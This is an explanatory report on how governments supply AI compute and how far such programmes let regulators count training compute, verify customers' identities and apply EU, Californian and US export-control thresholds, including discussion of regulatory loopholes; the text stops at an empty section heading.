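# Government procurement of AI compute and its effect on safety oversight

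## What is government AI compute, and what would safety overseers want from it?

Government AI compute is computing power that a state pays for, wholly or partly, so that researchers, companies or public agencies can train and run AI models. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) traces state purchases of computing power back to the first supercomputers, which public agencies wanted for defence, weather forecasting and research. AI became a leading reason to buy more only in the late 2010s, when large models began to need specialised chips in numbers that a handful of technology companies could afford but most universities and small firms could not. Governments have responded with subsidies, donated capacity and machines of their own.

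Officials who allocate government computing time are well placed to ask what people do with it, which gives safety overseers (regulators, state AI safety institutes and independent auditors) a reason to care how allocation programmes work. Few studies test how much overseers can learn from these programmes, so most conclusions rest on programme rules and on reasoning about who holds which records.

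### Compute, training runs and why overseers look there

An AI model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training run computes from data. Developers train models on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar AI chips, which perform many calculations at once. Providers usually bill by the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for thirty days use 720,000 GPU-hours. India's government had approved about 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. That is enough for each project to run about 55 chips for a month on average, though there are probably a few big projects and many small ones.

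A GPU-hour measures time, and a new chip does far more computation in an hour than an old one. Legal thresholds, such as those in the EU's AI Act, instead use the total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step). FLOPS, by contrast, measures speed, so a computer rated at one exaFLOPS performs 10^18 operations per second. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires knowing which chip was used and how heavily.

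*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest early case for monitoring compute. It compares compute with the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone with a dataset or an algorithm can copy it almost for free, and a regulator is unlikely to know who has a copy. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. Their owner can also shut a user out. A large training run is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of chips in one data centre, drawing a great deal of power.

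Advanced AI chips also come from very few firms. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU designs, and a few large providers dominated cloud computing, the renting of machines over the internet.

Sastry and colleagues distinguish the capacity of a set of machines from the amount of compute that went into a particular model, two measurements that people often confuse. Counting machines is easy, but methods for measuring the compute used for a model were, in their account, not yet fully standardised. An overseer who knows exactly how many chips are in a building may therefore have only an estimate of how much compute any one run used.

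Sastry and colleagues focus on training, even though most harm would come from use, because a finished model is hard to track. One copy runs on relatively little compute, its owner can share it online, and thieves can steal it. Part of this reasoning is now dated. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how developers now get extra capability after training by sampling many answers or letting a model reason for longer, sometimes using about as much compute as a small training run. It concludes that thresholds on training compute remain useful as a first screen but are not enough on their own. Sastry and colleagues had already acknowledged that narrow models with dangerous abilities might need little compute.

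They also worried about privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and the concentration of power, and recommended that governments leave small-scale compute alone. Applied to public programmes, that advice would exempt most users, since Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups need only small clusters of GPUs. If so, a safety overseer would be interested in a small number of large allocations, and the difficulty is identifying them. A treasury has reason to count everybody's compute hours because it pays for them.

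### Three designs and five roles

Governments supply compute in three main ways. The first is the vendor panel, or empanelment, in which the state approves a list of private suppliers and subsidises the use of their machines at agreed prices. India's IndiaAI Mission does this, with 15 approved providers as of August 2026. The second is compute credits, an allowance that users spend on a provider's machines and that either the government or the provider funds. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes how the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) passes on credits from firms such as Microsoft. The third is the state-owned cluster, a large group of linked computers that belongs to a public body. Examples include Isambard at the University of Bristol in Britain, the shared supercomputers of the EU's EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and Frontier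 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US.

In practice, programmes combine these arrangements. NAIRR also offers time on federal supercomputers. India has its panel, and a separate mission that began in 2015 had also installed 40 supercomputers in research and academic institutions by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026).

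The phrase "public compute" also conflates five roles: the payer, the owner of the machines, their operator, the allocator (who decides who gets time on them) and the user. On an ordinary commercial cloud, one company typically owns, operates and allocates. Government programmes divide these roles among different organisations, so different organisations hold different records. The operator gets the usage logs first, because the machines generate them as they run. The allocator reads the applications, so it has applicants' names and stated purposes. The payer gets invoices and whatever else the contract requires.

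In the table below, the rows on roles follow published rules and descriptions of the programmes. The last two rows are inferences from them.

| | Vendor panel (India) | Compute credits (NAIRR) | State-owned cluster (UK, EU, US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Government subsidy; the user pays the rest | Mainly donating companies, with federal money | Governments; in EuroHPC, half from the EU budget and half from member states |
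| Who owns the machines | Private vendors | Private providers; federal agencies for part | Public laboratories, publicly funded universities, EuroHPC |
| Who operates them | The vendors | Each provider | The host site |
| Who allocates time | The government, project by project | NAIRR's reviewers | Review committees; for part of EuroHPC, member states |
| Who uses them | Start-ups, researchers, public bodies | US-based researchers, educators, non-profits, start-ups | Mostly academic researchers, some firms |
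| Where the usage logs lie | With each vendor | With each provider | With the host site |
| Where the identity records lie | Application with the government, account with the vendor | Application with NAIRR, account with the provider | Application with the allocator, account with the host site |

Some of these cells leave out important detail. NAIRR is a government programme, but Davies and Vipra put the federal contribution to its pilot at $30 million and the private contribution at $80 million. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it, reports over 25 private-sector partners and over 800 research projects since 2024. In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre that will run the national portal and coordinate the providers. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will lead the centre on a five-year award of $35 million. Applications will go through one portal,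 but jobs will still run at many sites under many operators.

India's vendors keep ownership of their machines and can sell capacity to others. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that some are likely to offer it to global firms. A vendor's logs may therefore cover both subsidised and commercial customers, but the government has an obvious claim only to the records of subsidised customers.

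Public ownership does not put all the records in one place either. Under ACCESS, the NSF programme that gives researchers time on advanced computing systems, each "resource provider" site runs its own machines and a separate committee reviews the proposals. An overseer would have to combine the sites' records with the committee's. Unlike in the other designs, both institutions already answer to a public funder.

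### What overseers would want to do, and how it could fail

Compute accounting means measuring and recording how much compute each user and each training run consumed. India's 9.3 million GPU-hours are hours sanctioned, which is a starting point, but an overseer needs to know the hours used in each run. Accounting can fail even when every record is accurate. Suppose a developer trains a model halfway with one vendor on a panel, saves it, and finishes with another. Both vendors bill correctly, but neither total looks unusual and nobody adds them up.

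In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a provider checks who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, much as banks do. The check would fail if a start-up won subsidised compute hours while its real owner was a company that could not have applied, or if a start-up quietly resold its hours. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) lists preventing resale among the Indian government's conditions of access.

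Public programmes check applicants before granting access, but they mostly check eligibility. According to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, the pilot is open to US-based researchers and educators from universities, non-profits, public agencies and start-ups. Applicants log in with an ORCID iD, a personal identifier for researchers, and those without one are prompted to create it, according to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *NAIRR FAQ*. These checks establish that an applicant belongs to a permitted category, but reveal much less about who is backing the applicant. ACCESS also lets a project's allocation manager ask to add users after the award, so some users may not have been named in the application that reviewers saw.

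In a training-run audit, someone other than the developer examines what a training run did and whether it matched what the developer declared. The audit can fail even when the accounting and KYC checks succeed. For example, a university group could win compute time for a climate model and use it to train a model to write malicious software. The hours would match the award and the group would be who it claimed to be, so an auditor who arrived six months later with only the billing record would find nothing wrong.

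Telemetry, the measurements that machines record as they work, could narrow that gap somewhat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that classifiers can currently distinguish training from inference (the running of a finished model) by their computational signatures, but warns that this may become harder. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not distinguish training the climate model from training the malware model.

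Sastry and colleagues proposed measures similar to two of these tasks: compulsory reporting of large-scale training compute by cloud providers and developers, and monitoring of workloads by methods that protect privacy. They said that such ideas varied widely in readiness and that some still needed basic research. Judging by how public purchasing generally works, a government that funds the compute has an advantage over a regulator starting from nothing, because it can write duties into a contract or a condition of access without waiting for a new law. This does not show how far any programme has used that advantage.

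### How researchers classify the programmes, and what the programmes are for

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, listed five models of public compute. At one end, the state buys, owns and runs the machines. Next come publicly funded bodies at arm's length, partnerships with private firms, private provision with a public subsidy and, at the other end, vouchers. Most programmes were hybrids that borrowed private expertise while keeping some public oversight, and the institute saw a risk that this would give up public control. Existing classifications of public compute, including this one, do not sort it by what the state can see.

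Its final report, by Davies and Vipra, drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts. It reduced the scheme to four types: general-purpose public machines (EuroHPC), AI-focused public machines (the UK's AI Research Resource and NAIRR), networks of smaller facilities (China's municipal data centres) and market-based provision (India).

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a Vanderbilt University study of nine governments, uses different categories. In outsourced provision, the state contracts with private firms. In networked collaboration, it funds universities and research institutes, as Canada does. In state-corporate fusion, it works through investment funds and companies that it owns or influences, as in China and the United Arab Emirates. In a public option, the government funds and runs the service itself, as Japan does with its ABCI computing system.

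Davies and Vipra classify NAIRR as direct provision, whereas Sitaraman and Parek call it outsourced because companies donate most of its resources. Both are partly right, since the programme includes both kinds of provision. "Outsourced" seems the more useful label for an overseer, because it reflects the fact that most of the jobs run on companies' machines.

Sitaraman and Parek argue that outsourcing will "invariably" leave a state knowing less about AI systems, and so less able to buy or regulate them well. If they are right, that is a strong argument against panels and credits. But their support for the claim is a book on the US government's difficulties with digital projects, and their case studies describe programmes without measuring what officials know. Davies and Vipra make the milder claim that market-based provision gives public institutions less control over the infrastructure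 and what people build with it. Both claims are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested either by comparing what officials could find out under different designs.

Oversight was seldom the purpose of these programmes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 table of objectives in six jurisdictions includes scientific research, digital sovereignty, support for domestic industry and, for the US, global AI leadership, but not supervision of AI developers. The institute lists safety requirements among the conditions that programmes place on users, but its interviewees said the most common conditions were open publication and particular licences. Davies and Vipra suggest that governments explore adding safety testing. Nagar and Eaves mostly ask whether the programmes supply enough compute to the people who need it. Sitaraman and Parek compare their four approaches on state capacity, dependence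 on private firms, competition, national security and inequality, and leave regulation outside their scope.

NSF's call for bids to run the NAIRR operations centre provides for NSF's own programme office to oversee the award. Under the NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*, the leader of each user project submits about two paragraphs after one month, about two more after three months, and a three-page report at the end.

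## How is the compute used in a training run counted?

Billing systems record chips and hours, so somebody has to calculate a training run's total in FLOP, either from the hardware or from the model's design. The European Commission (2025) sets out both methods in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which it wrote for companies deciding whether the EU's AI Act covers their models.

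### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak rate of one chip, in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. Multiplying GPU-hours by 3,600 gives N × L.

Suppose a team trains a model on 1,024 chips for 30 days, or 737,280 GPU-hours. Each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that rate. One GPU-hour provides 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and the whole run uses about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP.

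Utilisation is the least reliable input. With the same chips running for the same month, the total is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 25 per cent utilisation and 1.6 × 10^24 at 60 per cent. The Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and it expects the developer to document its assumptions. A team that guesses 40 per cent stays within that margin only if the true figure is between 28 and 52 per cent, so it needs to measure utilisation.

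Even measured figures can be wrong. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time a chip was doing any work, so it can show nearly 100 per cent while the chip runs at 40 per cent of its peak arithmetic rate. Using that reading in the formula would make the example run look about two and a half times as large as it was.

The type of chip matters just as much. In the Commission's worked examples, an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips comes to about 10^23 FLOP, while a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100s comes to 6.5 × 10^23. The language model used less than twice the hours but about six times the compute. The number format also affects the peak rate. An H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

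### Counting from the model

The architecture method multiplies the operations needed for each token (a word or fragment of a word) by the number of tokens. For large language models of the usual transformer design that use all their parameters on every token, the Commission gives an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameters should change takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Repeated passes over the same text count each time. In one of the Commission's examples, the text has only 61 billion tokens, but the developer went through it 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

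By this method, a model with 10 billion parameters and 17.7 trillion tokens would need 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the 1,024-chip run. An overseer can usefully check one method against the other, because the operator of the machines already knows the number of chips and hours, while the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens. If the developer in the example declared only 3 trillion tokens, the chips would have averaged about 7 per cent utilisation. Bad engineering, crashes, experiments or an undeclared second model might explain that. No public programme appears to make this comparison routinely, but it needs only two more numbers from the developer.

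### The legal thresholds in GPU-hours

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong. The lower EU figure, 10^23, comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. A model trained with more compute than this ordinarily counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its developer then has documentation and copyright duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

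The table converts these figures into GPU-hours on a chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Threshold | At 25% utilisation | At 40% | At 60% | At 100% (the physical limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose model) | 111,000 | 69,000 | 46,000 | 28,000 |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 11.1 million | 6.9 million | 4.6 million | 2.8 million |
| 10^26 (California) | 111 million | 69 million | 46 million | 28 million |

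At 40 per cent utilisation, the 1,024-chip cluster would pass the lowest threshold in about three days, but it would need about nine months to reach 10^25 and nearly eight years to reach 10^26.

These figures were still current in the second half of 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave 10^23 as the indicative figure in July, and the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) set out the other two in August. New York and Illinois have adopted California's number, and a draft federal bill uses it too. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, but its *General FAQ* confirms that it will base enforcement on them.

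Two EU rules are especially relevant to bodies that allocate compute. The first requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross 10^25, which may be well before training ends. An allocator that approves seven million GPU-hours for one applicant gets the same early warning. Under the second, anyone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that only just passed 10^23, a third is about 23,000 GPU-hours, which a modest public grant could cover.

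### What belongs in the total

The arithmetic so far assumes that a single completed run produces the model. But developers also abandon runs, generate training data with other models and keep adjusting a model after its main run. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, because a developer that wants to stay under a threshold will otherwise move work into whatever category the rules leave out.

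One concern is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student can then take little compute to train even though the teacher took a lot. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model has a widely quoted budget of $6 million, which excludes the compute spent on R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used in making V3.

The Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, which Casper and colleagues supported. The final version leaves teacher models out and differs from Casper and colleagues' proposal in several other places.

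| Activity | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Count | Count |
| Abandoned runs | Count | Leave out, it seems, if they produced only lessons for the staff |
| Generating synthetic data | Count | Count, including samples later thrown away, unless the data are public |
| Training a teacher model | Count, unless it was already openly available | Leave out |
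| Fine-tuning purely for safety | Leave out, with a justification that an auditor can check | Count, because it changes the parameters |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training behind an open model used as the starting point | Leave out, unless the developer itself released it recently | Count |

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher model that it never releases, 10^24 to generate text with it and 5 × 10^24 to train a student model on that text. The student's total is 6 × 10^24 under the Commission's rules, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, but 2.6 × 10^25 under the rules Casper and colleagues propose, which is above it.

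Casper and colleagues seem right that leaving teacher models and synthetic data out of the count is a serious loophole. It would be awkward to close, because a developer that pays to query another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute that model took to train. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate the figure and would also set a separate cost threshold, since the price of the queries is on record. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's count covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That wording does not clearly cover teacher models or synthetic data.

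### The records a programme needs

To make exemptions and estimates checkable, Casper and colleagues want each developer to file an itemised report giving the purpose, calculation and total for every activity. The developer writes that report, however. A public programme that wants its own figure would need to keep at least:

- the type of chip, and preferably the number format, which together fix the peak rate;
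- the hours actually used, as opposed to approved or reserved, with measured utilisation;
- a project identifier that stays the same when the project wins more time or moves to another provider;
- a running total for each organisation, across all its requests and all providers.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job with its type, user, chip, GPU-hours, model and data. One sample entry ties 96,000 GPU-hours to a named user, a model, a training script and a dataset. They designed the log to show whether a company had shifted compute away from making its models more capable, but a procurement programme could ask for the same fields. The model and data entries would also help an auditor work out what a run was for.

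The running total is important and probably the hardest record to keep. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which introduced the term "compute accounting", notes that no single job on a cluster can use more compute than the customer's total there. An overseer can therefore clear most users without knowing what they ran. On the chips in the example, anyone who used fewer than 2.8 million GPU-hours cannot have done 10^25 FLOP of training.

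That reasoning fails when a developer splits a run between providers. If two vendors each supply two million GPU-hours, neither could have hosted a 10^25 FLOP run alone, but together they could have at about 70 per cent utilisation. Even an overseer who adds up the two accounts will miss any compute that the developer bought privately.

An invoice normally shows the chip type, the hours billed and the customer, which covers most of the hardware formula. It does not show utilisation, and cloud customers commonly pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. It also does not divide the hours among jobs, so a bill for 737,280 GPU-hours could reflect one run of 10^24 FLOP or a few hundred small experiments. Each vendor invoices only for its own machines. These limits are inferred from ordinary cloud billing, and a contract could require a more detailed invoice. The main advantage of invoices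 for an overseer is that they already exist and were written by somebody other than the developer.

### Are compute thresholds worth the trouble?

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that she calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted" and thinks the link between compute and danger is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for them to reduce risk much. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

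Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1 per cent is about 69,000 GPU-hours. A user could therefore change the behaviour of a very capable open model with an allocation too small to reach any systemic-risk threshold.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that giving a finished model more compute for each answer threatens the use of training-compute thresholds, because a model below the threshold could come to match models above it. He allows that a developer cannot use 100,000 times more compute this way and expect all of it to help, at least without considerable research. A threshold that also counted this later compute would be much harder to administer, because it would depend on how people used the model as well as on the model itself.

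Fixed compute thresholds also cover more models every year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. No model had crossed 10^26 when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US government's AI standards centre to replace the threshold with a definition based on capabilities.

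Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls them a simple but imprecise way to pick out models for closer attention. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), regard them as one tool among many and think it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better, since regulators can use both. They also point out that a regulator can estimate compute before training starts but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test.

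Hooker's argument is convincing against treating small training runs as safe, but weaker against counting compute at all. A regulator that switched to capability tests would still want to know who was doing large training runs, and a programme that subsidises GPU-hours has to count them anyway.

Legislators have so far kept compute thresholds but argued about where to set them. In the US, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, warning that it could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models near 10^27. In Europe, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported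 in April that the Commission had not committed to a change.

Under both the AI Act and SB 53, the developer makes the first estimate of training compute, and concern about this is growing. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), criticises the strictest duties for relying on these self-declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. California's law reflects a similar concern. The state's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

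## Who checks the identity of compute users, and what does the law require?

A usage log records how many GPU-hours an account used but not who controls the account, so someone has to ask customers for proof of identity and check it. Banks have done this for decades under anti-money-laundering laws, and proposals for checking compute customers borrow heavily from those laws.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains the first full proposal for checking the identity of compute customers. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require these checks, but only for customers using enough compute to train a leading model.

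### The steps of a check

Under their scheme, a compute provider would do six things:

1. It identifies the customer, collecting the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and checks these against government registries.
2. It finds the beneficial owners, meaning the people who really control the company. Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership.
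3. It asks in outline what the compute is for, and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
4. It watches for large or unexpected use, such as a contract that outgrows the stated project.
5. It keeps records of the large customers it supplied and those it refused.
6. It reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government has defined. Warning signs include a place on a US sanctions list, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

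The second step exists because shell companies, which have long helped criminals hide from the Treasury's investigators, could hide the real owner of a subsidised start-up just as well.

The third step is the weakest. Egan and Heim concede that a provider can rarely verify what a customer says about its plans, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest looking instead at chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are networked, all of which the provider knows from the order. This might reveal that a customer is training a model after promising only to run one, but not what the model is for.

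Egan and Heim would set the scheme's initial threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and revise it regularly. People may try to evade any published threshold. For example, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split their deposits, and the US made this "structuring" a crime. A developer could similarly split a training run between providers. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. A public allocator doesn't have this problem with its own awards because it already has the full list.

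Banking also shows that a rule may achieve little until regulators enforce it. US regulators neglected to enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### Four roles for the provider

Egan and Heim developed the idea with six colleagues in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives compute providers four roles. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they hold basic data on each customer's use, which investigators can consult after an incident. As verifiers, they check who customers are and whether their activity matches what they have reported. As enforcers, they cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines already fill the same four roles when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

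Providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing and for managing their machines. They cannot currently confirm what data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to its code and data. The paper also treats a technology company that trains on its own machines as its own customer, since otherwise the largest developers would escape oversight.

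Both papers are proposals, and *Governing Through the Cloud* describes itself as a conceptual model that is not ready to implement. No government has adopted either scheme in full, though the US has adopted parts of the idea, mostly for a different purpose.

### The American identity rule that stalled

An executive order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024). (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting raw computing capacity.) President Biden's AI order of October 2023 also called for reports on large training runs. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

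A proposed Department of Commerce rule would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their machines for large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The Secretary of Commerce could also have imposed prohibitions or conditions on customers from particular countries. The rule would not have covered American customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommended including those who used compute on the scale of leading models, because safety risks can also arise domestically.

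The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, told the department that the proposed rule's definition of covered services had no coherent scope, that companies could not tell what a "risk-based" identification programme had to contain, and that the rule overlooked which companies have access to customer information.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final version seems to have followed.

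### Identity checks through export control

Customer checks have since advanced through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. But since 2009 it had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

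Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship the chips themselves if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer is located elsewhere. The US Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this in May 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advises exporters to find out who owns the buyer before they ship.

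In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made know-your-customer (KYC) procedures a condition of some chip sales to China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS judges applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the exporter meets a long list of conditions. The exporter must describe the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures and list any intended remote users based in, or with owners in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents the chips out, it may not pass models trained on them to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

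A company in China thus does the screening, and a US exporter vouches for it. The rule requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips but requires no comparable outside test of the screening. BIS says it will confirm the exporter's certificates by "any methods it deems appropriate". How well that works will depend on inspections that the rule does not specify.

### The November 2026 rule

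*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in force since 19 November, covers rented compute. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if they know that it will supply "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS can regulate the rental without classifying it as an export.

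Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 16,000 and the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

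TPP measures capacity, whereas the EU and Californian thresholds measure the total computation in a training run. A customer could rent slightly fewer than 750 H100s for a year and, at 40 per cent utilisation, perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, without triggering the rule. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so two unconnected operators renting 500 H100s each to the same Chinese company would seem to stay below the rule's threshold.

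The duties on data centres and exporters are these:

- They must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.
- A data centre that starts supplying such a customer after it has received its chips needs a licence at that point.
- A data centre that was already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

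The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use. It also amends the record-keeping part of the export regulations, under which companies generally keep records for five years. That part has traditionally covered transaction paperwork, such as contracts and invoices, but not logs of what ran on the machines.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be a main subject of those comments. The firm also says some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

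Chips in data centres inside the US seem to fall outside the new control, because nobody exports them. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over remote access, including the power to issue licences and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Tim Scott, in December backed including a group of bills on chip sales to China in the annual defence bill, but it does not name them.

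### Who falls outside the rules

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing export restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) Export law separately bars use in weapons programmes, but the other tests mostly concern where a customer is based and who owns it, so a French or American company that trained a model to write malicious software would pass them.

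The rule covers public programmes abroad because it applies to data centres wherever they are. A vendor on India's panel that rents US-designed chips to global firms would have to check whether any of its large customers has a Chinese parent. The vendor would rarely need to check a subsidised start-up, since the average Indian award is far below the threshold.

The EU and the UK do not appear to have a counterpart to the 2024 US proposal. The EU's AI Act regulates those who develop, supply and use AI, but not companies that only rent out machines. Cybersecurity laws in both places cover cloud companies but concern the security of the service. Sanctions law forbids dealings with listed people and companies, which gives providers a reason to screen names but not to ask about training runs.

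India's law comes closer to Egan and Heim's list. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, directed data centres and cloud providers to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership pattern, and period and purpose of hire. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The directions apply to customers of any size, but CERT-In wrote them for cybersecurity, and they do not require providers to judge whether a customer's AI work is dangerous. Vendors on the Indian panel probably hold these records already, but an AI safety body would need legal power to request them.

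### Eligibility and risk

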